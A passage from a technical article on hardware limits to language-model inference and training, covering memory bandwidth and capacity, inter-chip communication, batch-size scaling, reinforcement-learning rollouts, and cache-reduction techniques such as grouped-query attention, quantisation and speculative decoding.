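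The third row shows that much more bandwidth would help a lot, but the machine would still leave four-fifths of its arithmetic capacity unused. A real chip with HBM4 would probably leave more unused, because makers usually raise arithmetic speed along with bandwidth.

### Bandwidth, capacity and communication as separate limits

Bandwidth determines how long each step takes, and capacity determines how many requests can share it. When memory is full and decode is memory-bound, the formulas above reduce to

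total tokens per second = (bandwidth / cache per request) × (1 − weights / memory)

For the 100,000-token case on the H100s, bandwidth is what limits output, even though memory is full. The first factor is about 1,640 and the second is 0.89. Doubling the bandwidth would double the output, while doubling the capacity would raise the second factor only to 0.95 and the output by 6 per cent. The machine could then hold 73 users instead of 34, but each would get tokens at half the speed.

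Capacity matters more when the weights take up most of the memory. If an operator runs the same model at 16 bits on two H100s, the weights fill 140 of the 160 GB, which leaves room for only six users with 10,000-token contexts. Doubling the capacity would make room for 54 users and raise total output 4.5-fold, while doubling the bandwidth would only double output. *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which batching spreads each read of the weights over more tokens, but each added user enlarges the stored cache, so capacity limits the gain.

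Communication between chips adds time to every step. When several chips share each layer, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before they can continue. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, or 240 per step for the example model. They make the favourable assumption that each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds when fewer than 16 chips take part, so communication adds only 0.05 milliseconds per step. At 10 microseconds each, the highest value they test, the exchanges would take 2.4 milliseconds and cut a single user's speed from about 380 tokens per second to 200. They would slow the 34 users with long contexts proportionally less, because those users' steps already take 23 milliseconds.

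The messages are small, since one token's list of numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 8 bits per number. Ma and Patterson therefore conclude that link latency matters more than bandwidth during decode. Latency also limits how much an operator can gain by adding chips. In the model by Davies and colleagues, using 16 times as many chips, 128 instead of 8, makes a single user's speed a little over four times as high, rising from 486 tokens per second to about 2,100. With 128 chips, communication takes nearly three-quarters of each step.

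### What measurements show

In the test of BERT and GPT-2 described earlier, Gholami and colleagues found that GPT-2 was slower even than BERT-Large, which did more operations. The result is now mainly of historical interest because each model served a single request, with no batch of requests to share the weights.

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested other researchers' assumption that decode becomes compute-bound in large batches. They used an H100 and small models that left room for hundreds of requests. Increasing the batch from 1 request to 256 multiplied the output of OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion weights, by only about 34, from 225 tokens per second to 7,607.

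The cause was mostly attention. Its arithmetic intensity stayed between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at every batch size, close to the value of 1 that the formula predicts for models that use 16-bit numbers and have as many key-value heads as query heads. In the largest batches, attention used 93 to 96 per cent of the memory bandwidth.

Memory was not the only limit. With the smallest model and a batch of 512, the GPU spent up to 30 per cent of the time waiting for the server's CPU to prepare the next step. Running two copies of that model on one GPU raised output by about a third, which would have been impossible if memory had been saturated throughout.

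The same tests show that an operator may gain little from very large batches. With batches limited to 96 requests, the smallest model produced 83 per cent of its maximum output, and users waited 14 milliseconds between tokens instead of 74.

In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements with newer software and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B. During decode, Mistral-7B used about 80 per cent of the memory bandwidth on average, while the matrix-multiplication circuits were active less than 30 per cent of the time. The intensity of its attention stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 as the batch's total context grew from about 2,000 tokens to 132,000. The formula predicts 4, because four query heads share each key-value head in this model.

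The two studies are good evidence for the mechanism, but they come from largely the same team and used an H100 variant with about half the usual memory bandwidth. Attention would also be memory-bound on the common version, but it would take up less of the total time, so output would keep rising up to larger batch sizes.

Researchers in Stockholm ran a separate check in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, using a version of the H100 with 3.9 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. In dense models, the multiplications by weight matrices ran at 92 per cent of the chip's compute throughput during prefill, but at 7.9 per cent during decode with one to eight requests.

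Even the lower figure overstates the useful work. The H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each request in a decode step fills only one row. The chip fills the rest with zeros, and the counter includes the operations on them. One multiplication in Llama 3 8B registered as 6.9 per cent of the chip's peak throughput, but its useful arithmetic was only about 0.11 per cent. Smaller blocks would not have made it faster, because memory bandwidth was the limit.

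The Stockholm tests also support the formula's prediction for long contexts. When Qwen3-14B ran with a context of about 16,000 tokens, attention took 10.5 per cent of the time for one request and 49.5 per cent for 32.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Using fewer weights speeds up decode for a single user because the chips can skip the rest.

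In a batch, different tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 32 requests would use about 163 of the 256 experts in a layer, and each of those would process fewer than two tokens on average. The chips would read nearly two-thirds of the expert weights and hardly reuse them. A batch would need about 9,400 requests to give each expert 295 tokens.

MoE models also need more memory than dense models for the same amount of arithmetic. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB, more than eight H100s can hold. Spreading the experts over more chips adds communication, since the system has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results.

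The Stockholm measurements suggest that the problem affects prefill as well as decode. During prefill, the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, reached only about 31 per cent of the chip's compute throughput.

### Long reasoning and agents

Reasoning models shift work from prefill to decode because they write so much before answering. The cache also grows with each token, so later tokens require more memory traffic than earlier ones. If the example model gets a 1,000-token prompt, the chips read about 100 GB of cache in total to write a 500-token reply and about 36,000 GB to write a 20,000-token reply. The longer reply has 40 times as many tokens but requires about 350 times as much cache reading. It also reduces the number of requests that can stay in memory until their replies are finished, from about 2,300 to about 165.

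In the 2026 tests by Recasens and colleagues, longer prompts raised Mistral-7B's total running time only modestly, while longer replies raised it to 26 seconds at 2,048 tokens.

Agents tend to build up long contexts from instructions, documents and the results of earlier steps. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity assumes a context of 262,000 tokens. At that length, the example model needs a 43 GB cache for each agent. The eight H100s have enough memory for only 13 such agents, which together use about 3 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

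An agent also pauses whenever it waits for a search or another program. During the pause, the system can keep the agent's cache in memory, where it takes up room that another request could use, or discard it and rebuild it when the agent resumes. Rebuilding a 100,000-token cache would occupy all eight chips for at least 1.7 seconds.

If the cache is still there, the chips only have to process the new text. The Stockholm researchers tested the extreme case, in which at most 16 tokens of each prompt were new. The average throughput of the matrix multiplications fell from 92 per cent to about 23 per cent, and in small batches this kind of prefill looked much like decode.

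With more new text, arithmetic becomes the limit again. For the example model with 100,000 tokens already in the cache, this happens at about 130 new tokens. A search result of 1,000 tokens would need 25 milliseconds of arithmetic but only 3 milliseconds of memory traffic. An agent may therefore alternate between the two limits, depending on how much new text it reads before it writes again.

### When arithmetic is the limit

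Long new prompts are the clearest case. Reading 100,000 tokens from scratch takes the example machine about 1.7 seconds at peak speed. Nearly half of that time goes to attention, which needs a total amount of computation in prefill that grows with the square of the prompt's length. When 34 users with contexts of that length share the machine, each token of a reply takes 0.69 milliseconds of machine time. Prefill therefore uses more machine time than decode unless the reply is longer than about 2,500 tokens, or about 5,000 if prefill runs at half its peak speed.

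Any general claim about what limits language models therefore depends on the typical lengths of prompts and replies. In their 2025 tests, Recasens and colleagues found that prefill took no more than about 5 per cent of the running time, but their prompts averaged 161 tokens and their replies 338. A service that summarises long reports could spend more time on prefill than on decode. According to Davies and colleagues, DeepSeek assigns ten times as many machines to decode as to prefill, so decode seems to be the larger load in at least one big service.

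Arithmetic can also limit decode when contexts are short and batches are large. In the model by Davies and colleagues, this happens with DeepSeek-V3 on all three of their chip designs with DRAM. They find few other cases where arithmetic is the limit. To fill such large batches, a service needs enough traffic to have hundreds or thousands of requests ready at once, and its users have to accept slower replies.

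Offline work removes the second condition, because nobody is waiting for each token. An operator with a million short texts to translate can run 900 requests at a time. For contexts above 1,500 tokens, decode on the example machine remains memory-bound however long the operator will wait, but many offline jobs do little decoding. If the model reads a 10,000-token document and answers with a five-token label, prefill takes about 97 milliseconds of machine time, while writing the label takes about a third of a millisecond per document in a batch of 300. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would finish that job sooner.

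## What limits the training of a language model

Training is more like prefill than decode, because the text already exists. The chips also process many passages together before changing any weights, so they can use each weight they read from memory for thousands of tokens.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use the example of Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion weights and was trained in batches of about 4 million tokens. If the work was divided in a typical way, each GPU multiplied a 12,288-by-6,144 block of weights by the data for 2,048 tokens. At two bytes per number, that is about 1,370 operations per byte, compared with about one for single-user decode at the same precision. Because the training figure is far above the H100's ridge point of 295, arithmetic usually limits training, although memory and communication help explain why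 large runs reach only about 40 per cent of peak speed.

### Sixteen bytes for every weight

Training needs much more memory than inference. For each weight, the chips compute a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. Common optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients. One widely used scheme stores the following:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
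|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The precise copy is there because a single update is often so small that it would vanish when rounded to 16 bits.

At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with a trillion weights takes 16 terabytes of memory, which would fill 200 H100s with 80 GB each before they processed any text. Running the finished model with 8-bit weights would take only 13 H100s.

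Large runs use far more than 200 chips, though. Training that model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 420 trillion useful operations per second per chip, finishing in three months would take about 36,000 H100s, and the 16 terabytes would fill about 0.5% of their memory. Memory capacity matters more for small jobs. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take the 200 chips about two hours, but an organisation with 50 chips couldn't start without moving some of the data to slower memory.

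### Storing activations or computing them again

The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer. In each training step, the chips run the text through the layers to make predictions (the forward pass), then work back from the last layer to compute the gradients (the backward pass). The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass.

In the 70-billion-weight example model, each token enters each of the 80 layers as a list of 8,192 numbers. Storing those lists at 16 bits per number takes 1.3 MB per token, or 86 GB for 65,536 tokens. The lists computed inside each layer take up more memory.

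To save memory, the chips can store only some of the activations and recompute the rest when the backward pass needs them. According to Gholami and colleagues, this can cut the memory for activations up to fivefold with 20 per cent more computation. Recomputing all the activations would repeat the whole forward pass, which would increase computation by a third, from six operations per weight and token to eight. Recomputation is worthwhile when memory is the limit, but it slows a run that is limited by arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest runs don't need it because their clusters have enough memory.

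### Splitting a run across chips

Developers divide a training run among chips in four main ways, and usually combine several. The last column, based on the formulas in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, shows how total traffic per update grows with the number of parts.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | When they communicate | Growth in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a share of the batch | once per update | in proportion |
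| Pipeline parallelism | some of the layers | when data pass to the next group | in proportion |
| Tensor parallelism | part of each weight matrix | after every one or two multiplications | with the square root, at large scale |
| Expert parallelism | some of the experts | in every layer | levels off |

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and must combine its gradients with those of all the other groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a large Llama run exchanged about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. If each exchange took 60 seconds and the chips couldn't compute in the meantime, the run would take about ten times as long.

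The copies also use memory, but they don't all need to store the same optimiser data. Each group can store the data for only a share of the weights, update that share and send the results to the rest. With 64 copies of the trillion-weight model, this reduces the memory needed for each copy from 16 terabytes to about 4.2, so each copy fits on 53 H100s instead of 200. Gholami and colleagues report that Microsoft's Zero framework, which removes this kind of duplication, let researchers train models eight times as large in the same memory.

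In pipeline parallelism, the later groups are idle until the first data reach them. Developers reduce this waiting by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the layers. With *p* groups and *m* microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each group idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*)

Eight groups are idle 47 per cent of the time with 8 microbatches and 18 per cent with 32. But smaller microbatches lower the arithmetic intensity, because each weight is used for fewer tokens each time it is read. Better schedules can remove nearly all the idle time by filling it with gradient calculations that no other group depends on, but these schedules need more memory.

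Combining the methods keeps traffic down because their numbers of parts multiply to give the number of chips, so each method can use fewer parts. Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs, using 64 copies of the model, each spread across 8 pipeline groups of 8 GPUs. If the model and batch stay the same, the traffic each chip must handle per second still grows with the fourth root of the number of chips, even with the best combination. Once the network is the limit, 16 times as many chips would make the run only about 8 times as fast.

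Mixture-of-experts models reach communication limits sooner. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes software for training such models on thousands of GPUs, reports that sending tokens to their experts became the main bottleneck once the developers had solved the memory problem. The computation for small experts also finishes before the next data arrive, so it can't fully hide the delay.

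### A limit on the size of a three-month run

Developers can't keep shortening a training run by adding chips, because some steps must happen in sequence. Each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, and each layer needs the output of the previous layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these constraints to calculate the largest model that any number of chips could train in a fixed time.

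Suppose a model has *N* weights and *L* layers, and trains on 20 tokens per weight, as the Chinchilla rule advises. With batches of *B* tokens, it needs 20*N*/*B* updates. Each layer has two multiplications in the forward pass and at least two in the backward pass that can't overlap. If each takes at least *t* seconds, however many chips share it, an update takes at least 4*Lt* seconds. The whole run must fit into the available time *T*:

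(20*N*/*B*) × 4*Lt* ≤ *T*, so *N* ≤ *TB* / (80*Lt*)

They set *T* at three months, *B* at 4 million tokens, *L* at 100 and *t* at 9 microseconds. The last figure is the sum of a measured minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100 and a similar allowance for the network. The largest possible model then has about 430 trillion weights and takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train. Training it would require over 2 billion updates, each finished in 3.6 milliseconds.

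Chips would become inefficient well before that point. As a cluster grows, each chip gets smaller matrices to multiply, which lowers the arithmetic intensity until the data take longer to move than to process. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that H100s training a dense model would fall below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain, their threshold for inefficiency, at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed rose more than memory and network speeds between the A100 and the H100.

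In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach the lower limit in about three years. The largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At Epoch AI's own growth rate of four to five times a year, reaching the limit would take closer to four years.

Faster hardware could raise the efficient limit, but mainly if several parts improve together. NVLink, in the table below, is Nvidia's fast connection between nearby GPUs.

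| H100s with | Efficient limit for a dense model (operations) |
|---|---|
| ordinary connections | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| unlimited network bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call combining the two improvements perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and they expect better connections to raise the limit at most a hundredfold. They see more potential in larger batches and shallower models. Both limits depend on the square of *B*/*L*, so doubling the batch would allow a run four times as large. Doubling the length of the run would have the same effect, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because their hardware and methods go out of date. Training on fewer tokens per weight would also help, but it would produce a worse model for the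 same computation.

Squaring also magnifies errors, and the two researchers consider their simple formulas accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. A direct test would be impractical because a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would occupy about 6 million H100s for three months at 42 per cent of peak speed. Cost could also stop developers first, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

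Training text might run out at a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the text and other data available by 2030 would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations.

### How large a batch can be

Larger batches give a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, but the benefit shrinks as the estimate improves. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the cost with a formula that fitted their experiments well:

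tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. Increasing the batch size further requires a lot more arithmetic and saves little time.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the usable batch size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of training tokens. Later research suggests faster growth. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows at about the square root of the number of tokens. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) found that the best batch size, a related quantity, grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. Both relationships held regardless of model size.

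This could raise the limit substantially. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would train about 13 trillion weights on 260 trillion tokens. For that run, Schaipp's formula gives a batch of about 96 million tokens, and one published in 2024 by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues gives about 105 million, compared with 4 million in the simple calculation. But the model would also be deeper, with about 300 layers by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule, so *B*/*L* would be about eight times as high and the limit about 65 times as high. Epoch AI got a similar result when it put Zhang's formula into the full model, where efficiency then fell at 3 × 10³⁰ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

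These figures rely on a long extrapolation. Bergsma and colleagues tested models with up to about 3 billion weights, and the model in this example has roughly 4,000 times as many. Schaipp's main fit also implies that a large enough model could predict text with almost no error, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) adds that the usable batch size changes during training. In models with 1 and 7 billion weights, it was close to zero at first, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly lower error with 43 per cent fewer updates.

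Another option is to begin the next update before the last one has finished, using gradients that are one step old. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) reports that the loss of quality depended most on batch size and was smaller with small batches. Delayed gradients are therefore harder to combine with the very large batches that would raise the latency limit.

Evidence since 2024 suggests that the limit is higher than about 2 × 10²⁸, but it doesn't show how much higher.

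### Reinforcement learning turns training into decode

The analysis so far applies to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning models. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of attempts.

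The model writes its attempts by decoding, which means generating them one token at a time. This takes about a third as much arithmetic as learning from the attempts but uses the chips much less efficiently. If the same chips do both jobs and learning runs at 40 per cent of peak speed, writing takes 57 per cent of the combined time when it runs at 10 per cent of peak, and 77 per cent when it runs at 4 per cent.

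Measurements mostly fall within this range. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that generation often took longer than learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures in which generation took about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, for long outputs, over 90 per cent of each step, and adds two new measurements. Several papers that propose faster generation, including *TAILROLL* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SRT* (2026) and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), also report how long generation took before the improvement.

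| Source | Setting | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | production-style requests | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same with longer reasoning | 58% |
| *TAILROLL* | attempts of up to 16,000 tokens | 62% |
| *EfficientRollout* | model with 7 billion weights | 64% |
| *SRT* | model with 1.5 billion weights, average of four methods | 65% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* | two training set-ups | 65–72% |

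These figures may not be typical of the largest developers. Several come from small models, and researchers who want to speed up generation have reason to choose jobs in which it takes a long time. The share also depends on the equipment. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) used 64 GPUs, each running its own copy of the model during generation, and notes that generation would take up more of each step with fewer copies or a larger model.

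As in other decoding, memory bandwidth is a major cause of slow generation during training, according to *SortedRL* (2026). Memory capacity can also be a problem because the cache competes for space with the weights, gradients and optimiser data, as *NgramRL* (2026) points out.

Much of the time also goes to waiting for a few long attempts. In one step that *EfficientRollout* measured with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, half the attempts finished within 10 seconds and 99 per cent within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds, so for three-quarters of that time the chips were working on at most 1 per cent of the attempts.

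Adding chips doesn't shorten the longest attempt, because the model has to generate its tokens one after another. *SortedRL* reports that one round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights. If every reinforcement learning update waited for such a round, three months would allow at most about 8,700 updates. The Llama pre-training run made one every 6.2 seconds. Sequential work therefore limits reinforcement learning at a far smaller scale than pre-training.

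Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training the model on finished attempts while it writes others. Some attempts then come from an older version of the model, which can distort the updates. *RL in the Wild* found that this approach raised throughput by about 60 per cent without making the model worse at its tasks. It keeps the chips busier, but the model still generates each attempt through decode.

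Training an agent adds further delays. Gholipour and colleagues note that an agent spends part of its attempts waiting for tools and reprocessing the growing context, and that the attempts vary even more in length.

### The limiting resource for each kind of training

| Kind of training | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Pre-training a dense model | arithmetic |
| Pre-training a mixture-of-experts model across many chips | arithmetic or communication between chips |
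| Fine-tuning a large model on a few chips | memory capacity |
| Pre-training at or above roughly 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations in three months | memory and network bandwidth, then latency |
| Reinforcement learning with long attempts | memory bandwidth and the length of the longest attempts |

Reinforcement learning still benefits from faster arithmetic. Suppose generation takes 65 per cent of each step and depends entirely on memory bandwidth, while the rest depends on arithmetic. Doubling the bandwidth would make the step 1.48 times as fast, and doubling the arithmetic speed would make it 1.21 times as fast. When pre-training a dense model below the scale limits, doubling the arithmetic speed could make the run nearly twice as fast, while doubling the memory bandwidth would change little.

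## How software and chip design reduce the demand for memory

The formulas for cache size and time per token also show where engineers can reduce the demand for memory. They can store fewer bytes per token, read fewer of the stored bytes, or do more computation with each read. Each method lowers accuracy or requires more arithmetic or engineering time. Chip designers can also supply more memory bandwidth or capacity.

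### Computing attention in blocks

During prefill, each query head scores every token against the others, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 100 million scores per head in each layer. A simple program writes these scores to memory and reads them back to compute attention weights, then writes those weights to memory and reads them back to average the values. For the example model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per score, these reads and writes move about 4,100 GB. They take 0.15 seconds on eight H100s, while all the arithmetic of prefill takes about 0.1 seconds.

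FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the full table of scores. The result for one token is a ratio of two sums over the tokens it looks at:

output = (sum of exp(score) × value) / (sum of exp(score))

A program can compute both sums piece by piece. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the chip's small internal memory, adds that block's share to the running sums and discards the scores. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, it subtracts the largest score so far from each score and rescales the sums when it finds a larger one. Reading the queries, keys and values once and writing the result once would move only about 30 GB. The program moves more than that because it has to reread some keys and values for later blocks.

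The method gives the same answer apart from rounding, but it requires some extra arithmetic, mainly in training, where the chips compute the scores again for the backward pass. Later versions adapt it to new chips and new kinds of attention, such as DeepSeek's FlashMLA (2025) for compressed caches. None of this helps decoding much, because a new token has only one row of scores and the chips still have to read the cache.

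### Fewer key-value heads

In the original transformer, every query head had its own keys and values. Multi-query attention (2019) shares one set across all heads, and grouped-query attention (2023) shares a few sets. Patel and Singh describe grouped-query attention as the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, because sharing a single set reduces quality somewhat.

The number of key-value heads is the only term in the cache formula that varies in the table. The figures are calculated for the example model running on eight H100s, with as many 100,000-token contexts as fit in memory.

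| Key-value heads | Bytes per token | Cache per user (GB) | Users | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,310,720 | 131 | 4 | 180 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 163,840 | 16.4 | 34 | 1,450 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 20,480 | 2.0 | 278 | 11,700 | 30% |

Total output rises about 65-fold from the first row to the last. Each user gets 42 to 45 tokens per second in every row, because the machine reads almost its whole memory at each step. The arithmetic per token doesn't change, since all 64 query heads still do their comparisons, but more of them use each byte read from memory. The last row assumes the eight chips can divide the single set of keys and values. If each chip had to keep its own copy, the gain over eight sets would disappear.

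DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced another approach, multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model in 2024. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which the chips compute the keys and values for all heads. Patel and Singh estimate that this takes roughly a tenth of the memory that separate heads need, with similar or better quality.

### Compressing and skipping parts of the context

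DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, also merges cache entries for neighboring tokens. Some layers merge the entries of every 4 tokens into one, and others merge every 128. Every layer also keeps the entries for the most recent tokens uncompressed. According to vLLM, a project that develops software for serving models, using one list as both key and value further halves the cache.

The layers with fourfold compression also use sparse attention. A small index scores the compressed entries, and the chips read only the most relevant ones in full. This reduces the bandwidth and arithmetic needed but not the memory capacity, because any entry might be relevant to the next token and has to stay available.

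*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger version of the model needs 10 per cent of the cache and 27 per cent of the operations per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2 per cent of the size it would be in an ordinary design with eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers.

Most of the remaining cache is in the layers that compress least. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives sizes for 32 requests of about 64,000 tokens each. The 21 layers with fourfold compression take up 14.1 GB, and everything else takes up 0.5 GB. The example model would need 344 GB for the same text.

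DeepSeek targeted those layers in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design in which several layers share one cache, stored in 4-bit numbers. The model needs 890 bytes of cache per token, a quarter as much as V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, and 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens take up 0.89 GB, compared with 164 GB in the example model.

V4.1-Flash also does less arithmetic on prompts. The upper 20 of its 40 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion weights per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating output. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the operations per generated token by only a quarter.

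The loss of quality from compression is hard to judge. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit caches marginal and reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, but the newer model has about twice as many weights and trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. It is clearer that compression complicates the engineering. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that each compressed entry depends on several tokens, which makes it harder for software to test guesses about the next tokens and discard the wrong ones.

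Linear attention, which dates from 2020 in its modern form, goes further and replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, much like an LSTM's. A fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text, so designers usually mix linear layers with ordinary ones. If 60 of the example model's 80 layers were linear, its cache would shrink to a quarter of its size, plus the small summaries. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses this three-to-one mix, with Gated DeltaNet as its linear method. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* covers a model with a 262,000-token context that also uses Gated DeltaNet.

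### Lower-precision numbers

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits saves memory and the time needed to read them. GPTQ, a method from 2022, reduces each weight to three or four bits. Patel and Singh report that models converted this way lose little accuracy, and that converting one with 175 billion weights takes a few GPU-hours.

Storing weights in fewer bits helps most when the weights fill most of the memory. Two H100s running the example model with 16-bit weights have room for only six users with 10,000-token contexts. With 4-bit weights, the model takes up 35 GB instead of 140 GB, which leaves room for 38 users.

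Activations are harder to shrink than weights. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are often around a hundred times as large as the rest. An 8-bit scale wide enough for them is too coarse for ordinary values. SmoothQuant (2022) rescales the activations and adjusts the weights to compensate. By 2026 the serving software SGLang could run V4's experts with 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights. SGLang's developers and Nvidia engineers call the loss of accuracy negligible on the website of PyTorch, an AI software project.

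This saving can't keep growing for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory each number takes by a factor of four, and there are few bits left to remove.

### Allocating and reusing the cache

Early serving software reserved memory for the longest reply a request might need. If an operator reserves space for 100,000 tokens per request, the example machine can hold 34 requests, even if the requests use only 10,000 tokens on average. PagedAttention, which vLLM's developers introduced in 2023, instead allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows and keeps a table of where each block is. The same machine could hold almost 350 of those requests. But the attention program has to gather scattered blocks, and the software needs a plan for when many texts grow at once and memory runs out.

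Newer models require more detailed memory accounting. V4's caches, for example, hold both long-lived entries and recent tokens that soon expire. SGLang's engineers report that budgeting memory separately for the two let each machine handle many more requests before running out.

Requests that begin with the same text, such as a common set of instructions or the earlier part of one agent's work, can also share a cache. AgentX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, replays the pattern of real coding sessions. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives a median prompt of 140,000 tokens, about 99 per cent of which could come from an existing cache. The example machine would take about 2.9 seconds to process the whole prompt, but only about 0.04 seconds to process 1,100 new tokens.

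To get this saving, the operator must store the cache between turns and send each turn to a machine that can access it. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that reuse collapses if turns of the same conversation go to different machines.

Caches that aren't in use can move to cheaper memory. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes systems that keep active caches in HBM, less active ones in ordinary DRAM and rarely used ones on flash drives. DRAM suits agents better than flash, because their caches change often and repeated writing wears flash out.

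Compression also makes slow, cheap storage much more useful, because a smaller cache loads faster. The example model's cache for 140,000 tokens takes up 23 GB. A flash card delivering 4 GB per second would need 5.7 seconds to load it, which is longer than recomputing it would take. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the same card could load a cache for the same number of tokens in about 0.03 seconds.

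### Drafting several tokens at once

In speculative decoding, which two Google teams developed in 2022 and 2023, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Checking four tokens requires reading the weights and the cache from memory once, the same as generating one token. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. Under the standard checking rule, the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

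If each draft has a chance *a* of passing and the small model writes *k* of them, the average number of tokens per check is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ

With three drafts, this gives 2.08 tokens at *a* = 0.57 and 2.53 at *a* = 0.70. In one run, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.70 after SGLang's engineers fixed a single line of code.

The method does extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, so it works best when the arithmetic circuits have spare capacity. Serving the 34 users with long contexts takes 3.7 per cent of the example machine's arithmetic capacity. Checking four tokens at a time would raise this to about 15 per cent, and memory would still be the limit. With 900 short requests, the arithmetic circuits are already fully used, and checking drafts that are then rejected would slow the machine down.

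*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports large gains from multi-token prediction when each user got fast replies, but worse results at the highest throughputs. Multi-token prediction is a newer form of speculative decoding in which the drafting module is part of the model. V4.1-Flash uses a successor called DSpark, which adjusts how many drafts to check based on its confidence in them.

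### Faster software on the same chips

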